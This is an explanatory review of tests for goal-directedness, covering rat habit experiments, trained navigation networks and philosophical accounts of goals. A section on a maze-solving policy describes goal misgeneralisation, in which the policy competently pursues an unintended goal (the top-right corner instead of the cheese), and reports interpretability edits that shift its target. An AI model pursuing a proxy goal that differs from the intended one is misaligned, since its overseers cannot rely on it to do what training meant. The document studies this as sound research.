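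Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because a defender can always blame some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and gave the example of rats that press a lever for sugar solution. When the rats are thirsty instead of hungry, their pressing changes only if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who skipped this step would wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the outcome, when they hadn't yet learned what it was worth to them when thirsty.

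They disagreed more deeply about mental states that don't lead to sensible action. Allen and Bekoff suggested that a bee's mental map, or a predator's image of its prey, could count as a mental state even if the behaviour it caused failed the tests. Heyes and Dickinson replied that nobody could then tell such behaviour from behaviour with no mental state behind it. Natural selection makes plenty of mindless behaviour look sensible in ordinary surroundings, so an experimenter has to test animals in unusual ones. This is a reason not to attribute a mental state to the bee until someone has evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the bee has no map.

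Other researchers have kept the tests but dropped some of the vocabulary. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its effects and their value. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, says that even the criteria of belief and desire carry unnecessary theoretical overhead.

### Does long training make rats stop passing?

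Adams later reported that moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food they have come to dislike, while rats with much more training press as much as before, even though they would refuse the food if offered it. Psychologists call such pressing a *habit*. The box or some signal in it now sets off the pressing, whether or not the rat wants the food.

The finding has not replicated consistently. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, many studies have found no such change, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether control by the goal instead grows stronger with training. Their overtrained rats, which earned food by making a certain number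 of presses, stayed sensitive to its value. A choice of actions doesn't always protect against habit, though, since the rats in *Stimulus control of habits* became insensitive even with two levers available.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) offers an explanation for some of the conflict. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, and pressing earned food in about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food was spoiled, although about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when pressing can earn food at any time in the session. The group then compared rats that could earn food in every tone with rats that could earn it in only half of them, giving both the same number of rewards. Only the rats that could earn food in every tone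 formed a habit.

Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable. This fits the results when the signal was a tone. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable, which Bouton cannot fully explain.

The habits were also easy to undo. Some overtrained rats ignored the spoiling of their food, as expected, but others that ate an unrelated kind of pellet just before the test pressed less. In another experiment, rats had a little training in one box and then a lot in a second. After the researchers spoiled the food in both boxes, the rats pressed out of habit in the second box, but according to the food's value in the first and in a third box where they had never pressed before. So a rat can fail the devaluation test even when it has everything it needs to pass.

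### Habits in people

The evidence that long training produces habits in people came mainly from one experiment. Tricomi and colleagues showed people abstract images that indicated which key would earn M&Ms or Fritos. Some practised on one day and others on three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

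Other groups could not reproduce this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by longer training, two in close copies of the snack experiment. Two later studies, one at several sites, also found that longer training had no effect. In both, most individuals had not changed their pressing after either amount of practice, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

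Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat their earnings during the test, so even someone who was full had a reason to collect more for later. The researchers therefore used money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, practicing for three days instead of one again made no difference, and this time most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss. In a reanalysis of the two earlier studies, people also pressed "out of habit" more often when eating had done less to put them off the snack.

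Another explanation for the failures, from Bouton, is that people did form habits but something in the procedure switched them back to goal-directed action. His results with rats make this possible, but nobody has identified which feature of the procedure is responsible, whereas Vázquez-Millán and colleagues measured the weakness they proposed. Practice may also need to last much longer. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people's responses feel more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to what the responses earned, and the researchers suggest that a measurable change could take weeks or months.

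Time pressure has a clearer effect. People who have to answer very quickly give the practised response even if it is now wrong, but the same people choose according to the outcome when they have longer to prepare.

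## Trained navigation networks

An engineer wrote Bug2's rule before the robot moved, whereas a neural network trained by reinforcement learning gets its rule through training. The network starts with random connection strengths and acts in a simulated world where some results, such as reaching a certain place, earn points. After each batch of attempts, a program adjusts the strengths to make the actions that led to more points more likely. The trained network is called a *policy*. Its connection strengths no longer change, so its rule is as fixed as a thermostat's. But a policy may have millions of connection strengths, and researchers have to work out by experiment what rule they produce.

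### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without vision. On each trip the agent receives the coordinates of its goal, for instance 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, and otherwise senses only its own position and heading. It can move 25 centimetres forward, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop, and a trip succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

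In training, the agent earned one point for each metre it cut from the shortest walking route to the goal, and 2.5 points for stopping in the right place. The researchers trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 simulated buildings, then tested it on 1,008 trips in 18 buildings it had not trained in.

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 62.5 per cent. A failed trip scores zero. For comparison, the researchers ran a Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits, and told it at each wall whether turning left or right was better.

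| Agent | Trips completed | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, without vision | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46% |
| Trained by another team, with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The trained agent also follows walls and spends most of a trip near one, although its reward favours straight lines. Wijmans and colleagues thought it did this because it did not know the building. When they trained agents of the same design in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls. Those agents failed every trip in a new building.

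Without a touch sensor, an agent can detect a wall only by comparing its position before and after a step. The network learned to do this. A simple classifier given the 3,072 numbers in the network's memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the last step had ended in a collision, and 96 per cent accurate when given only ten of them.

The memory also holds much older information. When the agent could use only its latest observation, it failed almost every trip, even though that observation included the goal's coordinates. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to the last 1,000 steps, in which it covers about 89 metres on average. So the rule is fixed, but it uses far more than a few stored numbers.

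Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by adapting an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. In Menzel's experiment, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took short cuts to the food instead of retracing the route. In the new version, one agent walked from a start to a goal, and the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent trained to use such memories. The second agent then travelled from the same start to the same goal with an efficiency of 85.0 per cent.

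Part of that improvement on 62.9 per cent comes from the researchers leaving out trips that the first agent had failed, rather than from the memory. The better comparison is with second agents that started with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same path. The agents with a trained network's memory beat both by 13 points. They did equally well on the return trip from goal to start, which a stored list of moves wouldn't explain.

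In a sample of 216 trips, the first agent walked at least one unnecessary loop in 62 per cent, and these loops averaged about 8 metres. The second agents cut out many of them, and sometimes crossed floor where the first agent had never been, such as the diagonal of a room. A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. When the agent had walked along one wall, the plan often showed another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

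The evidence for a map is weaker in agents that can see. When the researchers tried to draw floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, a trained memory gave better plans than an untrained one by one measure and worse plans by another. An agent that can see the room may have less need to store its layout.

These agents have an explicit target because the researchers supply one as input. In the single-building experiment, an agent went to different places in the same house when given different target coordinates, much as Bug2 does. Training taught it to get around the walls.

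Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, reached a similar result with agents that rarely earned points. The agents took nearly the shortest paths through unseen mazes and did much worse when the researchers disturbed the most informative parts of their internal activity. This shows that the agents use those parts, but a target shift would also have to send the agents somewhere else.

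### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that controls a mouse in a maze. The policy receives an image of the whole maze, including a piece of cheese, but no coordinates. Another team had trained it on 100,000 mazes in which the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Training rewarded the policy for reaching the cheese, but heading for the top-right corner worked almost as well.

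When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes went towards the corner, and sometimes reached neither. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a policy competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was supposed to teach. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

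A formula based on three distances predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or a short walk from the point where the routes split. For the same length of walk, it was also more likely to go if the cheese was closer to that point in a straight line. A planner that only minimised walking distance would ignore the straight-line distance, so cheese that is close in a straight line seems to attract the mouse even when a wall is in the way.

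A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry a little information about things other than the cheese's position.

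Next, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in one channel to a high value at the position where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct route, which allows comparison between long and short routes. The score averaged 0.647 over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

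These scores are average probabilities per step, not success rates for whole routes. If every step of a ten-step route has a probability of 0.9, the route scores 0.9, but the mouse walks it without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time. At 0.647 per step, the figure is about 1 per cent. The average covers both squares that the mouse reaches easily and squares that it hardly ever reaches.

The edits worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner, and for some squares they did not work at all. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits therefore shift the target only partially.

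The edit may move a target, or it may create a false impression of cheese, much as warming a thermostat with a lamp changes what the heater does without changing the set point. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was in the maze. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were hidden, which fits the false-impression reading. The fly has separate cells for its goal and its compass, but this network may use the same signal for the cheese the mouse sees and the cheese it seeks.

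The corner is a better candidate for something the network stores, because no object marks it. The researchers made the mouse more likely to go there by adding a pattern of activity to the network, but subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go.

A policy that misses the cheese might simply be bad at mazes rather than pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which compares training methods meant to prevent goal misgeneralization, checks for this by also scoring each policy on the unintended goal. Policies that scored poorly on the intended goal could still pursue the unintended one.

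A different edit tests whether an agent compares its present state with its goal. The agents in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) learn to represent places and goals as lists of numbers, and the similarity between the current place's list and the goal's list acts as an internal reward. The researchers gave one patch of a four-room maze the same numbers as the goal. Agents often detoured into the patch, even on trips where they went on to reach the real goal. The goal and walls had not moved, so the comparison must have drawn the agents there.

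### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of what each move does. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move.

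The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square to predict from which side, if any, the agent would later step onto the square, and in which direction, if any, it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers kept the agent still for five steps at the start, which suggests that the network was using the time to improve its plan.

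They then edited the plans. In levels built with a short and a long route to the same result, they added activity that stood for "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path in 56 to 81 per cent. Control edits of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the agent's path and 4 to 32 per cent for a box's path.

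In these levels, the agent detours around a barrier that exists only inside the network. The boxes still end up on the same marked squares, so the edit changes the route but not the target, the reverse of a target shift.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed how a network of the same type builds its plan. Some of its channels each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means the agent will push a box in that direction from there. The network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so another route can grow.

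This is a little like the acid that spread through the droplets' maze and labelled the way to the exit, except that the labels are inside the network. Growth in the network also has a limited range, which the researchers extended by multiplying the strength of the connections that lengthen routes by 1.4. A network trained on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level.

Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. In 88.1 per cent of cases, changing the values in the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a different move that the researchers had chosen.

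Eight more channels mostly mark the positions of the target squares. If moving one of these marks made the network push a box onto an ordinary square, that would be a target shift. It would raise the same question as the cheese, though, because the network reads the target squares from the picture.

### Goals and habits in trained policies

Mini and colleagues' mouse learned to go to the corner because it had often found the cheese there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how training leads to such preferences in small maze policies. Each policy first learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then trained with another. Brown and Young put each of the 108 policies in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that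 no policy had met in training.

Training did not require a policy to rank objects, because only one object earned a reward at a time, but the policies' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each policy, and the scores predicted which object the policy would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, so the latest task alone predicted poorly what a policy would pursue.

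Consistent choices do not show that a policy has a stored target. *E. coli* with more of one receptor than another also moves consistently towards one place in a gradient. A policy with a fixed strength of attraction to each shape and colour would also produce a ranking, and Brown and Young's model, which contains little more than such strengths, can predict much of the behaviour.

Changing the goal while everything else stays the same is a more direct test for habit. *EVOKE* (2026) does this with a language model that chooses actions in tasks such as online shopping. The model might be given a checkout page, a record of its past actions and a list of possible next ones. It should place the order if the goal is to buy now, and go back to the cart if the goal is to change the selection. A model that has learned only what people usually do on checkout pages will place the order in both cases.

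This is a target shift in which the target is part of the model's text input, like the address in a satnav. If each training situation comes with only one goal, a policy can get the right answers by linking familiar situations to habitual actions, without using the goal. The researchers therefore train the model on the same situations with different goals, so that an action that is right for one goal can be wrong for another and the model has to use the goal.

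A rat's devaluation test is harder in one respect, because the rat isn't told that the lever is no longer worth pressing, whereas the language model receives its new goal as text.

### Equal scores from different policies

A mouse trained to go to the cheese and a mouse trained to go to the top-right corner would both have scored well on the training mazes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that this problem, which they call *equifinality*, affects the evaluation of AI agents in general. In their example, two negotiators get the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats, so anyone who looked only at the discount would rate them equally.

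The negotiators are two systems that produce the same result in different ways. Von Bertalanffy used "equifinality" in another sense, for one system that reaches the same end state from different starting states. The room with proportional control and the leaky room without heating show both senses, because each settles at 18 degrees from any starting temperature and they do so by different means.

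Biologists took equifinality in the first sense as a sign that a system has a goal. But equifinality in the second sense is a reason to doubt that a result can reveal how a system reached it.

Cherep and colleagues describe a controller for simulated robots that can only switch each motor fully on or fully off. It scores as well on standard tests as controllers that can also choose values in between, but it could damage the hardware of a real robot. They also describe some simulated walking robots that get competitive scores from simple oscillators, which move the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignore the sensors. Sensor noise makes trained policies that use sensors do much worse, but it doesn't affect the oscillators.

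Nothing that happens to the robot changes the oscillators' output, so they are not feedback rules. On an undisturbed test track, they score close to policies that respond to every step. Sensor noise stops those policies but not the oscillators, so robustness to a disturbance can't be taken as a sign of a goal without knowing what the disturbance acts on.

Cherep and colleagues want evaluators to observe agents' behaviour and change their surroundings, and they treat the study of internal mechanisms as a separate, complementary task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two. It identifies weaknesses in purely behavioural measures and also examines agents' internal activity during a navigation task to find how they represent their surroundings and plans. A behavioural test would be enough to tell the two mice apart,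 because they would go to different places if the cheese were moved away from the corner.

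## Which tests tell the cases apart

A marble in a bowl and a rat at a lever both recover from a disturbance, so testing for recovery doesn't distinguish them. The table compares fifteen systems on eight tests, grouped by the section that describes them.

A "yes" or "no" without brackets is a result observed in an experiment or simulation. An entry in brackets is derived from the system's rule or equations. A question mark means that neither observation nor derivation settles the result, and a dash means that the test does not apply, for example because the system has no target to move. Under "cue shift", "yes" means that behaviour follows the cue. The detour columns cover dead ends and U-shaped walls, where the system must first move away from the end state. If a system steers by a stored position or heading, its bearing points straight through the wall, so its result is listed under "cue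 through wall".

| System | Many starts | Push | Detour, cue round wall | Detour, cue through wall | Cue shift | Target shift | Reversed effect | Devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A thermostat, a ball in a bowl and a room with a constant heater* | | | | | | | | |
| Marble in a bowl | (yes) | (yes) | – | (no) | – | – | – | – |
| Thermostat | (yes) | (yes) | – | – | (yes) | (yes) | (no) | (no) |
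| *Bacteria climbing a chemical gradient* | | | | | | | | |
| *E. coli* | yes | (yes) | (yes) | (shallow pockets only) | yes | – | (yes) | (no) |
| *Oil droplets and slime mould in mazes* | | | | | | | | |
| Oil droplet | (yes) | (yes) | yes | no | (yes) | – | (no) | – |
| Slime mould | (yes) | (yes) | yes | yes, on a clean floor | yes | – | ? | ? |
| *Wall-following robots* | | | | | | | | |
| Hand-on-wall robot, all walls connected | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) | – | (no) | (no) |
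| Common-sense robot | (yes) | (yes) | – | (no) | – | (yes) | (no) | (no) |
| Bug2 | (yes) | (yes) | – | (yes) | – | (yes) | (no) | (no) |
| I-Bug | yes | (yes) | ? | yes | (yes) | – | (no) | (no) |
| *Flies and worms that steer by a stored target* | | | | | | | | |
| Fruit fly holding a heading | yes | yes | – | (no) | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Roundworm | yes | (yes) | ? | ? | (yes) | ? | ? | ? |
| *Chicks and rats whose actions change their effect or value* | | | | | | | | |
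| Chick on the runway | yes | ? | ? | ? | yes | ? | mostly no | ? |
| Rat at a lever | ? | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | yes |
| *Trained navigation networks* | | | | | | | | |
| Network looking for cheese | ? | ? | – | yes | often | partly | (no) | (no) |
| Network without sight | yes | ? | – | yes | – | yes | ? | ? |

Every settled result for the many-starts and push tests is a pass, so these two, the oldest tests for a goal, don't tell the cases apart. A detour test doesn't either when the cue reaches around the wall, because the system then gets out by following the cue.

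When the cue passes through the wall, the results differ, but, as with the robots, they don't separate systems that have a target from those that don't. Neither I-Bug nor the oil droplet has a target, but only I-Bug gets out of the U.

Almost every system that uses a cue responds to a cue shift, so that test does little to tell them apart. The target shift does separate them, because the thermostat, the two robots with stored coordinates, the fly, and the network without sight all pass, while most of the others have no target to shift.

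Only the bacterium clearly passes the test that reverses an action's effect, and only the rat clearly passes the test that devalues an action's outcome. Counting passes doesn't give a valid ranking of the systems, because the bacterium passes a test that the chick fails, and the thermostat passes one that doesn't apply to the bacterium.

### A strict target shift

Changing almost anything inside a system changes what it does, so a target shift needs strict conditions if it is to show that a system has an explicit target. It takes four steps:

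1. Pick one variable inside the system, and predict which end state its new value will produce.
2. Check that the variable stays where it is when the outside world changes.
3. Change that variable and nothing else. The surroundings, and everything the system senses, must stay as they were.
4. Start the system from many places, disturb it, and put in its way the obstacles that it could get round before. It passes if it reaches the new end state as reliably as it reached the old one.

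The fourth step excludes a robot that replays a list of movements. If someone changes "four metres east" in its list to "four metres north", the robot stops at a new place. But if the robot starts two metres further west, it also stops two metres further west, so the list doesn't stand for any place.

The same step excludes the power knob on the constant heater. When it is 0 degrees outside, turning up the power can bring the room to 22.5 degrees, just as turning the proportional thermostat's dial to 25 does. But if the outside temperature then drops to −10, the room with the constant heater cools to 12.5, while the room with the thermostat cools only to 21.5.

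The second step is included because a false sensor reading can have the same effect as a new target. When it is 0 degrees outside, turning the dial from 20 to 22 makes the room settle at 19.8. Leaving the dial at 20 and fitting a sensor that reads 2 degrees too low has the same result, because the heater responds only to the difference between the dial setting and the sensor reading. The dial can be identified as the target because its setting stays the same when someone opens a window, while the sensor reading falls.

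The fly meets this condition, since its goal bump didn't move when the bar jumped. The cheese-seeking network doesn't clearly meet it, because the channels that mark the cheese may work as a sensor reading.

The network without sight passes the third step, even though it receives its target as an input, alongside its position and heading. The target coordinates don't describe anything in the house, so changing them doesn't give the network false information about its surroundings, whereas a false position would.

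The fly experiment covered only part of the test, because it included no obstacle and the researchers could predict only the angle between the fly's two new headings.

### Objections to the target shift

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed that systems that pursue a goal should be redirectable. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues objected in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome, so any parameter could count as a target.

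If you tilt a bowl, a marble in it rolls to a new resting place from every starting point and returns there after a nudge. The marble's movement doesn't change the tilt, so the tilt seems to pass the first two steps as well.

If the system is the marble alone, the bowl belongs to the surroundings, and tilting it breaks the third step. If the system includes the bowl, the tilt happens inside the system, and a different reply is needed. A system with an explicit target compares that target with its present state, so it must also have a reading of that state, which can be wrong. Someone can make a thermostat's reading wrong by warming its sensor with a lamp without heating the rest of the room, but the bowl has no reading of the marble's position to disturb.

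This reply implies that the heater which weakens as it warms would be a crude thermostat if it had a knob for adding a constant amount of heat. Raising the constant from 18 to 22.5 would have the same effect as turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 25. A lamp on the heating element would also make the heater weaken too soon, so by these standards the device has both a target and a reading. Calling it a thermostat seems right, since the knob does everything that a dial does. A knob that multiplied the heater's output would not qualify. With a quarter more output at every temperature, the room would settle at about 18.4 degrees instead of 18 and would resist the weather a little more strongly. Such a knob mostly changes how hard the system works and hardly changes the temperature at which the room settles.

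The second objection is that an ordinary thermostat passes, though it is too simple to have a goal. The thermostat should pass, because the test is for an end state that the system stores and works towards, and the dial setting is one. People who find this absurd probably think a goal also requires something like learning or caring about the result. The thermostat fails the tests for those, because it would still switch on an air conditioner to warm a cold room if one replaced its heater, and it keeps heating when nobody wants the room warm.

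The third objection is the practical one that experimenters can turn a dial or edit a program, but they can't open every system and find the right variable. They can sometimes set the target from outside, by giving a person a new address or a language model a new instruction, if the message contains no information about the surroundings. They can also sometimes mislead the system about its own position, for example by lifting a robot and setting it down elsewhere, but that gives weaker evidence.

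Where no such test is possible, the case remains undecided. Many failed attempts also leave it undecided, because an experimenter who changes the wrong variable, or only one of several that hold the same target, will see little happen. The debate about body weight is unresolved because nobody has either found a stored level of fat or shown that there is none.

### The cat at the mousehole

Philosophers who tried, as Braithwaite did, to define goals by behaviour alone ran into a related problem. As Tugby recounts, Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1963 that such definitions leave out behaviour that never reaches its goal. A cat crouching at a mousehole is surely after a mouse, but if no mouse comes out, there is no catch from which to infer the goal.

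Dropping the demand for success makes things worse, because the crouching then fits too many goals, such as catching a mouse and catching a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

Some writers define a system's goals by its attractors, the states towards which it tends. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, note that if a goal is simply an attractor, a system can never fail, since wherever it ends up was its goal. They add that the main goal of every living thing would then be death.

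The natural way to repair a purely behavioural definition is to ask what the system would do. On this version, the cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared. Tugby thinks this is the best hope for such a definition, but shows that it runs into the same counterexamples as a similar attempt to define dispositions, such as being fragile or electrically live.

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant anything touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if you touched it. In Tugby's version, the cat's owner offers it salmon at the moment the mouse appears. The cat was after a mouse until then, but it loses interest, so it would not catch the mouse.

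David Lewis revised the definition of dispositions to require that the thing keep the relevant inner properties for long enough. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if its state of mind did not change. This solves the salmon case, but in other counterexamples the inner properties don't change. Uranium above a critical mass is disposed to a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent the reaction without changing the uranium. Similarly, a bird of prey may always miss because its prey casts confusing shadows.

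Conversely, something may produce the right result without having the disposition. Lewis's example is a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would annoy a neighbour so much that he would tear it apart. Scheffler had already found a parallel case. The cat would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the definition cream would be a goal of its crouching.

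The condition "provided that nothing interferes" is hard to specify. Nobody can list every possible interference, and if an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition is trivially true.

Tugby suggests giving up the attempt to reduce goals to behaviour. On this view, being goal-directed is a real property of a system, a power to reach an outcome flexibly. The system has this power even if the outcome never comes about, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. This allows for failure, but an experimenter can't use it to find out which power the cat has.

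Others have proposed that a system's inner representation of its goal determines what that goal is. Tugby's doubt that a thermostat can represent anything matters less if we ask only whether a stored variable steers the system. On a night too cold for the on-off thermostat to bring the room to 20 degrees, someone can turn the dial down to 10. The room will cool to about 10 and stay there, so the dial was setting the heater's target temperature. A robot enclosed by a wall never reaches stored coordinates outside it, but if an experimenter changes them to a point inside, the robot will go there.

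A target shift can give the wrong result in the ways Tugby describes. If turning the dial blew a fuse, a thermostat with a working target would fail the test. If the dial were connected to nothing, but a caretaker read it and adjusted a constant heater by hand, the room would pass with no thermostat in it. These cases are a problem for anyone who defines a target as whatever passes the test. They are much less of a problem for an experimenter, who can check for a blown fuse or a caretaker without first listing everything that could interfere.

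When nobody is going to look inside a system, such as a cat, the best evidence of its goal may be what it does after failing. Barandiaran and Rama argue that this response is part of what makes behaviour purposeful. The system may adjust what it did, try another method, or give up and turn to something else that serves the same wider purpose. A cat that leaves one mousehole and settles at another was probably not waiting for a bird. Endless repetition counts against a goal, as with a broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle. I-Bug therefore does badly when a closed wall surrounds its beacon, since it goes round forever. Bug2 stops, but Barandiaran and Rama would not count that as evidence of a goal either, because a machine that merely halts may be indifferent to having failed.

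They apply their account to a well-known mistake that infants make between 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the adult hides it in place B while the infant watches, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A. Anyone who took the end of the reach as the goal would say the infant wanted the empty hiding place.

### Which description predicts better?

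Daniel Dennett had a different answer to the question of when something has a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. One can assume that it will do what it is designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs.

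Taken alone, the strategy applies very widely. It can describe a thermostat as turning off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking the second-best. Every system in the table could be described this way, so the useful question is whether the strategy predicts a system better than a plainer description does.

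Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that question into a calculation. A *device* description says which output follows each input. An *agent* description names a goal and says that the system usually takes the best action towards it, with some rate of error. Let *M*_d be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to everything the system did, and let *M*_g be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

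*P*(agent) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g)

One test compares agent and device descriptions of a triangle that moves about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions chose each move from the previous move and what was in the cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were about 900 times as likely as the device descriptions. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions were more than a hundred million times as likely. They were also much more likely when it turned at every wall it met, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

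The method can classify something as an agent even when it moves inefficiently. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. The classification depends more on which goals the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It was clearly an agent when the descriptions let its goal change on the way, but a device when they allowed only fixed goals.

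Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat only informally, and treat it as a borderline case. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same switching, so *M*_d and *M*_g are about equal and the probability is about a half. This seems a fair comparison of the two descriptions, but it doesn't show whether there is a dial. The heater that weakens as it warms would get the same score as a proportional controller.

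The method may also count a fixed rule as an agent. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses good moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing it as a device takes a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while describing it as an agent can be as short as "it wants to win".

### Would it adapt?

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might therefore pass as an agent. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

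Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now let the ice get so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. The two numbers change places, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left. If it does, the mouse is an agent in their sense. If it goes on choosing right, it isn't.

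The change has to be one that the mouse can discover, so it must last over many trials. A single unexpected slip tests nothing.

These tests can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it only uses as a means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse goes, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse would respond to a change in where the cheese is likely to be even if getting the cheese had no further effects, so the cheese is what it wants.

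If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a trained network whose connection strengths are fixed. It would behave differently only after retraining, so the training process is the agent and the network alone generally isn't. AlphaGo's policy network therefore counts as an agent if the test is which description is shorter, but not if the test is whether it would adapt.

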